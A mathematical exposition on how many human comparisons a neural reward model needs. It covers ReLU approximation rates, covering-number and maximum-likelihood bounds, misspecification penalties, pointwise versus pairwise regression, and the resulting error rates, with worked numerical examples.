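The exponent 2β/d is twice the β/d of the cell construction, but for wide networks the difference comes only from counting width instead of weights. A fully connected network of width M₁ and depth M₂ has about M₁²M₂ weights. If only the width grows, the number of weights W grows as M₁², and the error falls as W^(−β/d), as before. If only the depth grows, W grows as M₂, and the error falls as W^(−2β/d). A very deep network therefore needs fewer weights, about 316 instead of 100,000 in the example with d = 10, ignoring constants.

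It does this by storing many Taylor coefficients in a single weight. In the example, the construction would group the 100,000 cells into 316 blocks of 316 cells. The coefficients of neighbouring cells differ little, so a few bits per cell are enough to record the changes from one cell to the next. The binary digits of one weight hold these bits for a whole block. Yarotsky first proved the faster rate, for β up to 1, in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018), and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended it to all β.

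For a given x, the network selects the weight for the right block and reads its digits in order until it reaches the cell that contains x. To read a digit, it doubles the number and removes the whole part. For example, 0.6875 is 0.1011 in binary. Doubling it gives 1.375, so the first digit is 1 and 0.375 remains. Doubling again gives 0.75, so the next digit is 0. A pair of ReLU units with very large weights approximates the jump from 0 to 1. Since each digit takes a few layers, the depth has to grow almost in proportion to the number of weights.

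Using fewer weights requires more precision in each one. At the fastest rate, each weight needs about ε^(−d/(2β)) bits, or 316 in the example, while a standard double-precision number has 53. The weights must also jump as the reward changes, because an earlier theorem by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli shows that if the weights vary continuously with the function, the error cannot fall faster than W^(−β/d) over the whole class. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect such networks to be hard to train by the usual gradient methods, which change the weights in small steps. Lu and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns the worst case, and that many functions in practice might still allow weights that vary continuously.

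ReLU networks cannot beat the exponent 2β/d, however deep they are. *Riemannian Neural Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk's results as the sharp description of the possible rates.

Making a network very deep also does not reduce its capacity, the number of distinguishably different functions that its class contains. The weights must still hold about 100,000 bits in total. Schmidt-Hieber's lower bound reflects this, since it applies to the product of weights and depth, and 316 weights times 316 layers is again about 100,000. The number of comparisons needed to fit a network depends on its capacity, so a very deep network does not need fewer comparisons just because it has fewer weights.

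Bounds on capacity usually also need a limit on the size of the weights. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneous approximation of a smooth function and its derivatives*, call such a limit essential for controlling the error on new data. They approximate Hölder functions with all weights at most 1 in absolute value, using units such as the squared ReLU, which can compute squares exactly. Luo and colleagues assume weights between −1 and 1 when they bound the estimation error, but their approximation bound restricts only width and depth, so the network that approximates the reward well may lie outside the class whose estimation error they bound.

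## How many comparisons does a network of a given size need?

A larger network class can come closer to the true reward, but it also contains more wrong rewards that might fit the recorded choices by luck. Suppose the class is a list of N candidates, one of which is the true reward. The chance that a given wrong candidate fits the record better than the true reward shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons n. The chance that at least one wrong candidate fits better is up to N times as large, so n has to grow in proportion to log N. Wu and colleagues analyse a finite list of this kind, and their bounds contain the logarithm of its length.

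A class of networks is infinite because the weights vary continuously, but many of the networks compute almost the same function. The analysis therefore counts functions within a small distance of each other as one. We assume here that some network in the class equals the true reward exactly, so the approximation error ε is zero.

### Covering and bracketing numbers

The covering number N(δ) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within δ of one of them at every input. One example is the class of functions on [0,1] with f(0) = 0 and |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K|x − x′|, which is the case β = 1 of Hölder smoothness. If we divide the interval into steps of length δ/K, f changes by at most δ in each step. All the zigzag paths that start at zero and rise or fall by exactly δ in every step then form a cover.

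For any f, some path stays within δ of it. At each step, the path goes up if f will end the step above the path's current height, and down otherwise. If the path starts a step within δ of f, then f ends the step at most 2δ from where the path started, and the path's move brings it back to within δ of f. During the step, the difference between f and the path only rises or only falls, so it stays within δ throughout. Each of the K/δ steps can go up or down, so N(δ) is at most 2^(K/δ), with the exponent rounded up.

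A much smaller cover is impossible. If the steps are slightly longer than δ/K, two different zigzags are more than 2δ apart at the end of the first step where they differ, so no function lies within δ of both. For K = 1 and δ = 0.1, the covering number is therefore between 2⁹ = 512 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Halving δ roughly squares this number. For functions of smoothness β in d dimensions, log N(δ) grows as δ^(−d/β), like the number of bits a network needs to represent every smooth reward.

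The likelihood proof needs functions that lie above the fitted choice probabilities, not just near them. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other, and contains every function between them. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets of a given width needed to contain the class. A cover of the rewards gives brackets for the choice probabilities. If f lies within δ of g everywhere, their reward gaps for any pair differ by at most 2δ. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so their choice probabilities differ by at most δ/2. Subtracting δ/2 from the probabilities under g and adding δ/2 to them gives the two ends of a bracket of width δ that contains the probabilities under f. The bracketing number at width δ is therefore at most N(δ).

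### Covering a class of ReLU networks

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, define a class of sparse networks by limits on its dimensions and weights. Let L be the depth and W the number of nonzero weights, including the constants that units add. Let U be the width, counting the inputs as a layer. Every weight lies between −τ and τ, with τ at least 1, and every input coordinate lies between −B and B. Then

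log N(δ) ≤ W · log( 2L²(UB + 2)τ^L U^(L+1) / δ ).

Li and colleagues use this bound without proving it. To derive it, we take two networks that have nonzero weights in the same places and whose corresponding weights differ by at most h. Let a_l be the largest possible output of any unit in layer l, with a₀ = B for the inputs. Each unit adds up at most U products and a constant, so a_l ≤ τ(U·a_(l−1) + 1).

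Let e_l be the largest difference between the two networks' outputs in layer l. The changed weights in that layer contribute at most h(U·a_(l−1) + 1). Differences from the layer before contribute at most τU·e_(l−1), and the ReLU operation never enlarges a difference. So

e_l ≤ h(U·a_(l−1) + 1) + τU·e_(l−1).

If τU is at least 2, summing a geometric series gives U·a_(l−1) + 1 ≤ (τU)^(l−1)(UB + 2). A change made in layer l then passes through L − l further layers, each of which can multiply it by τU. Each layer's changes therefore add at most h(τU)^(L−1)(UB + 2) to the final difference, and the total is

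e_L ≤ hL(UB + 2)(τU)^(L−1).

Small changes in a network's weights can cause much larger changes in its output. A fully connected network with ten inputs, ten layers and ten units per layer has about 1,000 weights. With τ = B = 1, changing every weight by h could change the output by up to 1.2 × 10¹¹ times h.

To build a cover of radius δ, we choose h so that the right-hand side equals δ, then round every weight to a value on a grid. A grid of at most 2τ/h values is enough to have one within h of every weight. The network has at most 2LU² places for weights, so there are at most (2LU²)^W/W! ways to choose W of them. For W of 4 or more, this is at most (LU²)^W. For each choice of places, there are at most (2τ/h)^W ways to assign grid values to the weights, and multiplying the two counts gives the bound.

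The amplification increases log N only modestly because it appears inside the logarithm. For the ten-layer network and δ = 0.00001, each weight contributes about 45 to log N, for a total of 44,600. In general, log N is at most of order W·L·log(τU) + W·log(1/δ), ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. When the depth grows only as log(1/ε), as in Yarotsky's construction, log N is W times logarithmic factors. For a very deep network, the factor L matters more and cancels the benefit of packing many coefficients into each weight.

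When Li and colleagues apply the bound, they mistakenly print the number of comparisons, n, instead of the number of weights as the exponent in the expression for N. With that exponent, log N would grow at least in proportion to n, and the error bound would never shrink. Their final theorem has the correct form.

Luo and colleagues use a covering bound by Shen that also divides by the factorial of the width for each hidden layer. Reordering the units in a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, so the different orders don't need to be counted separately. For the ten-layer network, this lowers log N by only about 140 out of 44,000.

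### The maximum-likelihood bound

The proof below follows Li and colleagues, but with two options instead of their three. For each pair shown, let p(y) be the true probability of the choice y and q̂(y) its probability under the fitted network. The true reward is in the class, and the fitted network has the highest likelihood in the class, so

Σᵢ log( q̂(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ) ) ≥ 0.

Let q̄ be the upper function of a bracket of width 1/n that contains q̂. Since q̄ is never below q̂, the inequality still holds with q̄ in place of q̂. The fitted network depends on the data, but q̄ comes from a list of at most N = N(1/n) functions that we can fix beforehand.

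For one function q̄ from the list, how likely is it to do at least as well as the truth? We halve the log-likelihood ratio, which doesn't change its sign, and take the exponential. For a single comparison this gives √(q̄(y)/p(y)), whose average over the person's choice is

Σ_y p(y)·√(q̄(y)/p(y)) = Σ_y √(p(y)q̄(y)).

The sum on the right is the Hellinger affinity, and A denotes its average over the pairs. If q̄ were an exact probability, A would be 1 − E[H²(p, q̄)]/2, where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, so A would be below 1 for any wrong candidate. Without the halving, the average would be Σ_y q̄(y), which is about 1 however wrong the candidate is.

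The comparisons are independent, so the product of these square roots over all n comparisons has expected value Aⁿ. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds Aⁿ·N/η with probability at most η/N. The union bound adds up these chances over the list. With probability at least 1 − η, every q̄ in it satisfies

½ Σᵢ log( q̄(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ) ) ≤ n·log A + log(N/η).

For the q̄ above the fitted network, the left-hand side is at least zero. Because log A ≤ A − 1, this gives

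1 − A ≤ log(N/η)/n.

It remains to get from q̄ back to the fitted probabilities. The two values of q̄ add up to at most 1 + 1/n, so E[H²(p, q̄)] ≤ 2(1 − A) + 1/n. The squared Hellinger distance between q̄ and q̂ is at most 1/n. By the triangle inequality, E[H²(p, q̂)] is at most twice the sum of these two bounds, and therefore

E[H²(p, q̂)] ≤ 4(log(N/η) + 1)/n.

In the earlier example, A has a reward one point above B, and a wrong candidate gives them equal scores. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.057 and the affinity is 0.971. After 100 comparisons of A with B, the candidate has at most about a 5% chance of fitting the data at least as well as the true rewards. After 1,000, the chance is below one in a trillion. A candidate much closer to the true rewards can take far more comparisons to rule out, but choosing it would also do less harm.

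To get a bound on the average over data sets, we replace log(1/η) by 1. If the two inputs in each pair are independent draws, the curvature inequality for the Hellinger distance then gives

mean squared reward error ≤ 10(log N + 2)/(n·σ′(R)),

again averaged over data sets. For a fixed network class and reward range, the error therefore falls as 1/n, apart from a logarithm.

Li and colleagues end this part of the proof by bounding the squared total difference in choice probabilities, with a factor of 20 in front of log(N/η)/n. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a Hellinger bound with the same leading factor of 4 as above. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour. The result also applies to comparisons, because a comparison is a one-step demonstration in which the person picks one of two options.

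Their theorem also allows for imperfect training. If the fitted network's average loss on the recorded comparisons is up to ω above the lowest in the class, the bound rises by 2ω. This matters for neural networks because gradient training isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss. To keep the extra term below 0.01, the average loss must be within 0.005 of the minimum, which a developer usually doesn't know.

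For linear rewards with W coefficients, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound is of order W·log(n/W)/n. They also prove that no estimator can guarantee a squared error in the coefficients below order W/n, when the error is weighted by the curvature of the loss. For fixed W, the 1/n rate is therefore the best possible up to a logarithmic factor.

### Why uniform convergence gives a slower rate

Luo and colleagues take another route. Let M(f) be the expected loss of a reward function f, and M_n(f) its average loss on the n recorded choices. The excess loss of the fitted reward r̂ over the true reward r is

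M(r̂) − M(r) = [M(r̂) − M_n(r̂)] + [M_n(r̂) − M_n(r)] + [M_n(r) − M(r)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because r̂ has the lowest recorded loss in the class. The excess loss is therefore at most twice the largest gap between M and M_n over the class. Bounding this gap for all functions at once is called uniform convergence.

If reward gaps lie between −R and R, the loss for a single comparison lies in an interval of length R. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the chance that the average loss of one function strays far from its expected value. A union bound over a cover of radius 1/n extends this to the whole class, and with probability at least 1 − η the excess loss is at most

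R·√(2 log(2N/η)/n) + 8/n.

Luo and colleagues' version has different constants and covers other choice models. They multiply the terms for network size and confidence in their main statement, but correctly add them in the proof.

The table compares the two rates, ignoring constants, for the network with 1,000 weights and 100,000 comparisons. In the first row, log N is set to the number of weights, and in the second it comes from the covering bound for the ten-layer network.

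| log N | Maximum-likelihood proof, log N / n | Uniform convergence, √(log N / n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 44,600 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

In the first row, uniform convergence would need 10 million comparisons to reach 0.01. With the full covering bound, reaching 0.01 takes about 5 million comparisons by the likelihood proof and about 530 million by uniform convergence. Including the constant factor of 4 raises the faster bound at 100,000 comparisons from 0.45 to 1.8. Since a squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, even that bound barely limits the error for this small network.

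Uniform convergence gives a slower rate because it bounds the fluctuations in the losses of the fitted and true rewards separately. Both losses are computed from the same choices, so their fluctuations nearly cancel when the rewards are similar. Suppose the true reward gap between A and B is 1 and a candidate reward gives a gap of 1.1. For one comparison, the loss under the true reward has a standard deviation of about 0.44, but the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of only 0.044. The candidate's expected loss is 0.00097 higher. Reducing the standard error of the average difference to that size takes about 2,100 comparisons, while doing the same for the average loss takes about 210,000.

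More generally, suppose a candidate's reward gaps are off by about s. Its excess loss is of order s², while the random error in the difference of average losses is of order s/√n. For one candidate, random error can mask the excess loss only if s² is at most of order 1/n. For N candidates at once, this threshold rises to order (log N)/n. Uniform convergence instead uses a random error of order 1/√n for every candidate, even one almost identical to the truth. The likelihood proof compares excess loss with random error only implicitly, through the affinity, which accounts for both because it depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods.

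Luo and colleagues' method gives a slower final rate, with half the exponent of n, but it has two advantages. Its bound holds for all the networks in the class at once, so it also limits the gap between training loss and expected loss for a network whose training stopped early. The method also doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The likelihood proof does, because it cancels p(y) against the probability that people actually choose y.

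### More weights than comparisons

When W is larger than n, both bounds based on counting weights are useless. The reward model in *OR Else* has about a million adjustable weights and 8,000 comparisons, so W/n is 125, but the squared Hellinger distance is at most 2. Reducing W/n to 0.01 would take 100 million comparisons. A linear reward on the same 2,048 coordinates would reduce the ratio to 0.26, but a linear class is much less likely to contain the true reward.

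A network can predict well even when the upper bound is useless. Luo and colleagues trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million weights on 16,384 simulated comparisons. As size increased, performance improved and then got worse, in line with the theory, but a broad range of sizes did almost equally well. The covering bound allows for every setting of the weights within the limits, including ones that training is unlikely to reach.

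Norm-based bounds measure capacity by the size of the weights instead of their number. In the simplest case, the reward is linear, f(x) = w·x, with D coefficients whose absolute values add up to A. Draw k coordinates at random, picking coordinate j with probability |wⱼ|/A, and average the values A·sign(wⱼ)·xⱼ. This average has expected value w·x and variance at most A²B²/k. At least one possible draw must therefore approximate f to within AB/√k in root-mean-square error over the data. There are at most (2D)^k possible draws, so for this kind of distance, taking k = (AB/δ)² gives

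log N(δ) ≤ (AB/δ)² · log(2D),

apart from rounding k up. With a million coefficients, AB = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is about 1,450. The number of coefficients now appears only inside the logarithm, and their size has moved outside it.

The drawback is that the error falls more slowly as n grows, because log N now grows as 1/δ² and shrinking the radius to 1/n would make it grow as n². If a radius of δ adds about δ² to the squared error, the best δ gives an error of order AB·√(log(2D)/n). For a million coefficients, 8,000 comparisons and AB = 1, that is 0.04, compared with 125 from counting coefficients. The error bound is proportional to AB, so it is useful only if the weights are small.

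For deep networks, Luo and colleagues point to the norm-based bounds that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published in 2017. Those bounds multiply together the spectral norms of the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A further factor depends on how far the weights are from fixed reference values. The spectral norm corresponds to τU in the covering argument, where τU was 10 for every layer of the example. For ten layers, the product is 2.6 if each spectral norm is 1.1, and 1,024 if each is 2. Because the product is outside the logarithm, such a bound is useful for a deep network only if the spectral norms are close to 1 or below.

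## What if no network in the class equals the true reward?

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so no finite network can exactly equal a curved reward. This is class misspecification, in which people may still choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but the class does not contain the reward behind their choices. The likelihood proof relied on the class containing this reward, so without that assumption it needs an extra term that depends on the approximation error ε. The size of this term determines how closely the network has to match the reward.

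### A straight line fitted to a curved reward

Suppose people dislike answers that are very short or very long. Let x be the length of an answer, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 with every value equally likely, and let the true reward be r(x) = 1 − x². A developer fits a linear reward f(x) = wx to comparisons between independently drawn answers.

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the w with the lowest expected loss. Replacing every x by −x changes neither the data distribution nor the true rewards, so w and −w have the same expected loss. The expected loss is strictly convex in w, so its only minimum is at w = 0. The fitted reward is therefore constant and gives each option in every comparison a 50% chance of being preferred. Its mean squared reward error is the variance of x², which is 1/5 − 1/9, or about 0.089.

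With n comparisons, the fitted slope also varies around zero by chance, with a variance of about 6/n. A slope of w adds w²/3 to the error, so the expected error is about 0.089 + 2/n. If the developer adds an x² term, the class contains the true reward and the expected error is about 4/n.

| Comparisons n | Straight line | Line plus x² term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.004 |
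| 10,000 | 0.0891 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0889 | 0.000004 |

More data cannot reduce the straight line's error below 0.0889. With fewer than about 20 comparisons, the line would still be the better choice because it has only one coefficient to estimate, although these formulas are rough for such small n.

A similar floor appears in guarantees for policies. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* considers a linear reward model when the true reward is not linear. Its bound on the gap in reward between the trained policy and the best one includes a constant proportional to the mismatch between the true reward and its best linear fit. Because the gap is in units of reward, a linear term in it corresponds to a quadratic term in a squared error. The paper also analyses direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. With this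 method, the gap can still shrink to zero as data are added, if the developer tunes the penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy. This result assumes that the best penalised policy belongs to the class being searched.

The floor depends on the class of networks, and a larger class lowers it. A small ReLU network can replace the straight line with m straight pieces of equal width. With the best choice of constant, its largest error on 1 − x² is ε = 1/(2m²), which is 0.5 for one piece and 0.005 for ten.

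### Where the likelihood proof breaks

Let f\* be the network in the class closest to the true reward, and let q\*(y) be the probability it gives to the choice y. As before, p(y) is the true probability and q̂(y) the fitted one. The fitted network has the highest likelihood in the class, so it does at least as well on the recorded choices as f\*. It may do worse than the true reward, which is no longer in the class. What remains is

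Σᵢ log( q̂(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ) ) ≥ −S, where S = Σᵢ log( p(yᵢ)/q\*(yᵢ) ).

S is the amount by which the true reward beats f\* on the recorded choices. The original proof had zero in place of −S. Its other steps never use the assumption that the class contains the true reward, and carrying S through them gives

E[H²(p, q̂)] ≤ 4(log(N/η) + 1)/n + 2S/n.

### A linear penalty

Li and colleagues bound S one comparison at a time. Since f\* is within ε of the true reward at every input, replacing the true reward with f\* changes the reward gap for any pair by at most 2ε. The slope of log σ lies between 0 and 1, so the log-probability of either choice also changes by at most 2ε. Summing over the n comparisons gives S ≤ 2εn, which raises the bound on the squared Hellinger distance by 4ε.

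This holds for every possible record of choices. For three-option comparisons, Li and colleagues allow each log-probability to change by 4ε, but 2ε is enough there too. The logarithm of the normalising sum changes by at most ε, because its derivatives with respect to the three rewards add up to one. Later lines of the proof don't track the constant in front of ε carefully, but this doesn't affect the order of the bound. Li and colleagues describe accounting for misspecification as novel in the analysis of maximum likelihood, though statisticians were already studying estimation over approximating classes, called sieves, in the 1990s.

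If the inputs in each pair are independent draws, the curvature inequality turns the extra 4ε into 10ε/σ′(R) in the bound on the mean squared reward error. With rewards between 0 and 1, as Li and colleagues assume, this is about 51ε. The bound on the squared error therefore includes a term proportional to ε rather than ε². To reach a mean squared error of order ε₀², Li and colleagues choose a network whose largest error is ε₀², although a network that is off by ε₀ everywhere has a mean squared error of ε₀².

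### Why the penalty should be quadratic

The linear bound assumes that every comparison has the outcome least favourable to f\*. Suppose A's true reward is 1 above B's and the gap is 1.2 under f\*, which is possible with ε = 0.1. The loss under f\* is 0.050 lower than under the true reward when the person picks A, and 0.150 higher when the person picks B. A wins 73% of the time, so the loss rises by only 0.0038 on average, about a fiftieth of the 0.2 that the linear bound allows.

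In general, the expected value of each term in S is the divergence KL(p, q\*). If u is the true reward gap and v the gap under f\*, this equals ½σ′(z)(v − u)² for some z between them. Since σ′ is never above 1/4 and the gaps differ by at most 2ε,

KL(p, q\*) ≤ (u − v)²/8 ≤ ε²/2.

This step needs no limit on the reward range, because it uses the largest value of σ′ and not the smallest.

S is random, so a bound on its expected value is not enough. Bernstein's inequality limits how much a sum of independent terms differs from its expected value, using the terms' variances and largest deviations. It applies here if people follow the Bradley-Terry model and their choices are independent given the pairs shown. The function f\* must also be fixed before the data arrive, and it is, because it depends only on the class and the true reward. This step needs no union bound over the class because it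 involves only one function.

For a given pair, the two possible values of log(p/q\*) differ by exactly |u − v|. Their variance is p(1 − p)(u − v)², where p is the probability of one of the choices, so it is at most ε². Neither value is more than 2ε from the mean. With probability at least 1 − η, therefore,

S ≤ nε²/2 + ε√(2n log(1/η)) + (2/3)ε log(1/η).

The middle term is at most nε²/2 + log(1/η), by the inequality 2√(ab) ≤ a + b. For ε up to 1 this gives S ≤ nε² + 2 log(1/η). Substituting it into the earlier bound, we get

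E[H²(p, q̂)] ≤ 2ε² + 4(log(N/η) + log(1/η) + 1)/n

with probability at least 1 − 2η. The penalty has fallen from 4ε to 2ε².

Hoeffding's inequality would give the same leading terms, since each summand has a range of only 2ε. Bernstein's inequality does better when f\* is very accurate on most inputs and off by ε on a few, because the expected value and variance of S both depend on the average of (u − v)², which can be far below its maximum.

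For the mean squared reward error, the penalty becomes 5ε²/σ′(R). This step also requires the true and fitted rewards to each have a range of at most R. A developer who knows an interval of length R that contains the true rewards can meet this requirement by clipping every network's output to that interval, which never moves f\* further from the true reward.

The table gives both penalties for the reward 1 − x², where R = 1.

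| Straight pieces m | ε | Linear penalty, 10ε/σ′(R) | Quadratic penalty, 5ε²/σ′(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 6.4 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 0.00000006 |

When R = 1, the mean squared reward error cannot exceed 1, so the entries above 1 are useless. Even with unlimited data, the linear penalty with ten pieces is almost three times the actual error of the flat line.

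The quadratic penalty has the right power of ε, but its constant is larger than necessary. With unlimited data, the fitted network has the lowest average divergence in the class, so that divergence is at most ε²/2. By the curvature bound, the mean squared reward error is then at most ε²/(2σ′(R)), or 2.5ε² for R = 1. The finite-sample proof gives a bound ten times as large because it uses the Hellinger distance. No function made of m equal pieces can have a mean squared error below 0.36ε² on this reward. For one piece, this lower bound is 0.089, the error of the flat line.

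The network must be much larger if the penalty is linear in ε than if it is quadratic. Ignoring constants, keeping the penalty near 0.01 requires ε = 0.01 in the linear case and ε = 0.1 in the quadratic one. For β = 2 and d = 10, the cell construction then needs 10 billion weights and 100,000 weights, respectively. The larger class also has a larger estimation error, so the guaranteed error falls more slowly with n when the penalty is linear.

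### A penalty from the Rényi divergence

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound S in a different way, for any class of probability models and independent observations. Their bound uses the Rényi divergence, which for comparisons and an order α above 1 is

D_α(p, q\*) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[(p(y)/q\*(y))^(α−1)].

The average is over pairs and the choices people make. As α approaches 1, D_α approaches the average Kullback-Leibler divergence. Larger orders give more weight to choices that are much more likely under the truth than under the model, and as α goes to infinity, only the largest ratio between the two probabilities matters. For A and B in the example, the divergence of order 2 is 0.0079, about twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.0038.

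The proof multiplies the ratios (p/q\*)^(α−1) over all n comparisons. The expected value of this product is e^(n(α−1)D_α), and Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

S ≤ n·D_α(p, q\*) + log(1/η)/(α − 1).

The bound holds for every α above 1, so we can choose the one that gives the smallest total. An α close to 1 makes the divergence small but the last term large. If p/q\* never exceeds B, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take α = 1 + 1/(1 + log B) and prove that D_α is at most twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The bound on E[H²(p, q̂)] therefore contains 4·E[KL(p, q\*)], plus a term of order (1 + log B)·log(1/η)/n.

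This does yield the quadratic penalty for reward models. The log-probabilities under f\* and under the true reward differ by at most 2ε, so log B ≤ 2ε, and the average divergence is at most ε²/2. The penalty is then 2ε², the same as Bernstein's inequality gives. The theorem doesn't require the class to be linear or convex, so it covers neural networks. The largest ratio is finite here whenever ε is finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that in other settings it can be infinite even when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is finite, which would make this version of the bound useless.

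### Misspecification that same-prompt pairs cancel

Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the choice probabilities for same-prompt comparisons, so the class doesn't need to represent that constant. If the true reward is f(prompt, response) + b(prompt), a class that contains f can fit those probabilities perfectly even if it cannot represent b. For same-prompt data, ε can therefore be measured after shifting each prompt's rewards by the constant that makes ε smallest.

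Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study how much this cancellation helps. They assume that the true reward has the form above, with f in the class and b arbitrary. Their data are noisy numerical scores, not choices, and each prompt has several scored responses. Pointwise regression fits the scores by least squares, while pairwise regression fits the differences between scores for the same prompt.

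Leaving out b can make pointwise regression rank answers of different lengths in the wrong order. Suppose medical answers have length 2 or 3, coding answers have length 0 or 1, and all four are equally common. The true reward falls by 1 for each unit of length, and every medical answer gets 5 extra points. The rewards at lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then 0, −1, 3 and 2. A straight line fitted to these four scores has a slope of +1, so it ranks the longer answer higher on every prompt. Fitting the differences within each prompt gives the correct slope of −1.

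For a finite class, Lee and colleagues' bound for pointwise regression includes twice the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves on the scores. Their bound for pairwise regression has no such term. Both bounds apply to the error after centring within each prompt. They also construct a case in which pairwise regression finds the best responses with probability approaching one as prompts are added, while pointwise regression keeps choosing worse ones with high probability.

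The factor of two in the pointwise bound reflects a limit of least squares. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier result that least squares over an arbitrary finite class cannot reduce this factor to one while keeping an estimation error of order (log N)/n. Other estimators can, and Lee and colleagues adapt one of them to grouped data.

Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't help when the part of the reward that the network can't represent depends on the answer. In the example with r(x) = 1 − x², the straight line gets the differences between answers wrong, so its error stays at 0.089 even if both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt.

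Pairing can also waste information. Suppose only 1% of responses have a feature that affects the reward. Then only about 2% of same-prompt pairs contain one response with the feature and one without, and the other pairs provide no information about its effect. For linear classes, Lee and colleagues measure this problem by the ratio of the largest difference between two responses' features to the typical difference. The square of this ratio multiplies a term in the pairwise bound that falls as the inverse square of the number of scores. Pointwise regression has a corresponding term based on the features themselves, and either term can be larger. So fitting the scores directly can be better when the class contains the true reward and informative pairs are rare.

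When a policy uses the fitted rewards, a small average error on the recorded responses guarantees good decisions only if those responses adequately cover the ones a good policy would choose. Lee and colleagues use a standard coverage argument to turn their error bounds into bounds on the reward the policy loses.

Their simulations show the same trade-off. With 200 prompts and eight responses to each, pointwise regression lost less reward whenever b was zero and the data contained any of the rarer responses. When 2% of responses were rarer ones, pairwise regression became better as b grew. In a test with a language model, they fitted linear rewards to 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, pairwise regression lost less reward for all three sets of scores. At 512 responses, it lost 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% less.

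These results don't automatically carry over to a reward model fitted to human choices. The prompt term b still cancels, but Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off between bias and variance holds for the logistic loss. Pointwise fitting also requires scores, which a dataset containing only choices doesn't have.

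## How fast does the error fall as comparisons are added?

More comparisons cannot reduce the approximation error ε, so the network has to grow with the data, but slowly enough that the estimation error also keeps falling. For a reward of smoothness β on the cube [0,1]^d, Yarotsky's construction reaches error ε with about ε^(−d/β) weights, and the logarithm of the covering number is about as large. Both figures, and the rates derived from them, leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

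### Balancing the two errors

With the likelihood proof and the quadratic penalty, the mean squared reward error is at most of order

ε² + ε^(−d/β)/n.

As ε shrinks, the first term falls and the second rises. We choose the ε at which they are equal. Any other ε makes one of the two terms larger than this common value, so the sum is at most twice the smallest it could be. Equality means ε^(2+d/β) = 1/n, which gives

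ε = n^(−β/(2β+d)) and a mean squared reward error of n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

With the linear penalty, the bound is ε + ε^(−d/β)/n. The terms are equal when ε^(1+d/β) = 1/n, and the error is then n^(−β/(β+d)).

With uniform convergence, the estimation term is under a square root, so the bound with a linear penalty is ε + √(ε^(−d/β)/n). Setting the two terms equal and squaring gives ε² = ε^(−d/β)/n, the same equation as with the quadratic penalty. The best network is therefore the same size, but the guaranteed error is ε = n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of ε².

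The table works these out for β = 2, d = 10 and a million comparisons, with all constants set to 1.

| Bound | Weights | Guaranteed error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood proof, quadratic penalty | 19,000 | 0.019 | 2/7 | 11 times |
| Likelihood proof, linear penalty | 100,000 | 0.10 | 1/6 | 64 times |
| Uniform convergence, linear penalty | 19,000 | 0.14 | 1/7 | 128 times |

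Increasing the number of comparisons from the 8,000 pairs in *OR Else* to the million in Tülu 3 would divide the error by 4.0, 2.2 and 2.0 under the three rates, respectively. All three exponents depend only on the ratio d/β, so doubling the smoothness helps as much as halving the dimension. If d were 2,048, the full number of coordinates in *OR Else*, halving the error would require 2^513 times as much data even at the fastest of these rates.

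Choosing the best size requires β and d, which developers don't know. They can instead try several sizes and keep the one that best predicts comparisons they held back from training. The quadratic bound rises more when the network is too large than when it is too small by the same factor. The sum of its two terms rises from 0.039 to 0.20 with ten times the best number of weights, and to 0.050 with a tenth of that number.

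### Three published theorems

Theorem 4.4 of Li and colleagues gives the rate n^(−β/(β+d)), where d is the number of features that determine the reward. Their bound, ε₀² + ε₀^(−2d/β)/n, resembles the quadratic balance, but the exponent in the second term is twice as large because their network has to reach an error of ε₀² instead of ε₀.

Li and colleagues' later theorem on policy evaluation uses a reward network with about n^(d/(2β+d)) weights, although the size in Theorem 4.4 is n^(d/(β+d)). The smaller network gives an error rate of only n^(−β/(2β+d)) with the linear penalty, but it is still the right choice because the rate with the quadratic penalty is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). They note that their result nearly matches the one for directly observed rewards when the reward is very smooth. With β = 20 and d = 10, the exponent is 0.67 for comparisons and 0.8 for observed rewards, but for a rough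 reward in many dimensions the two differ by almost a factor of two.

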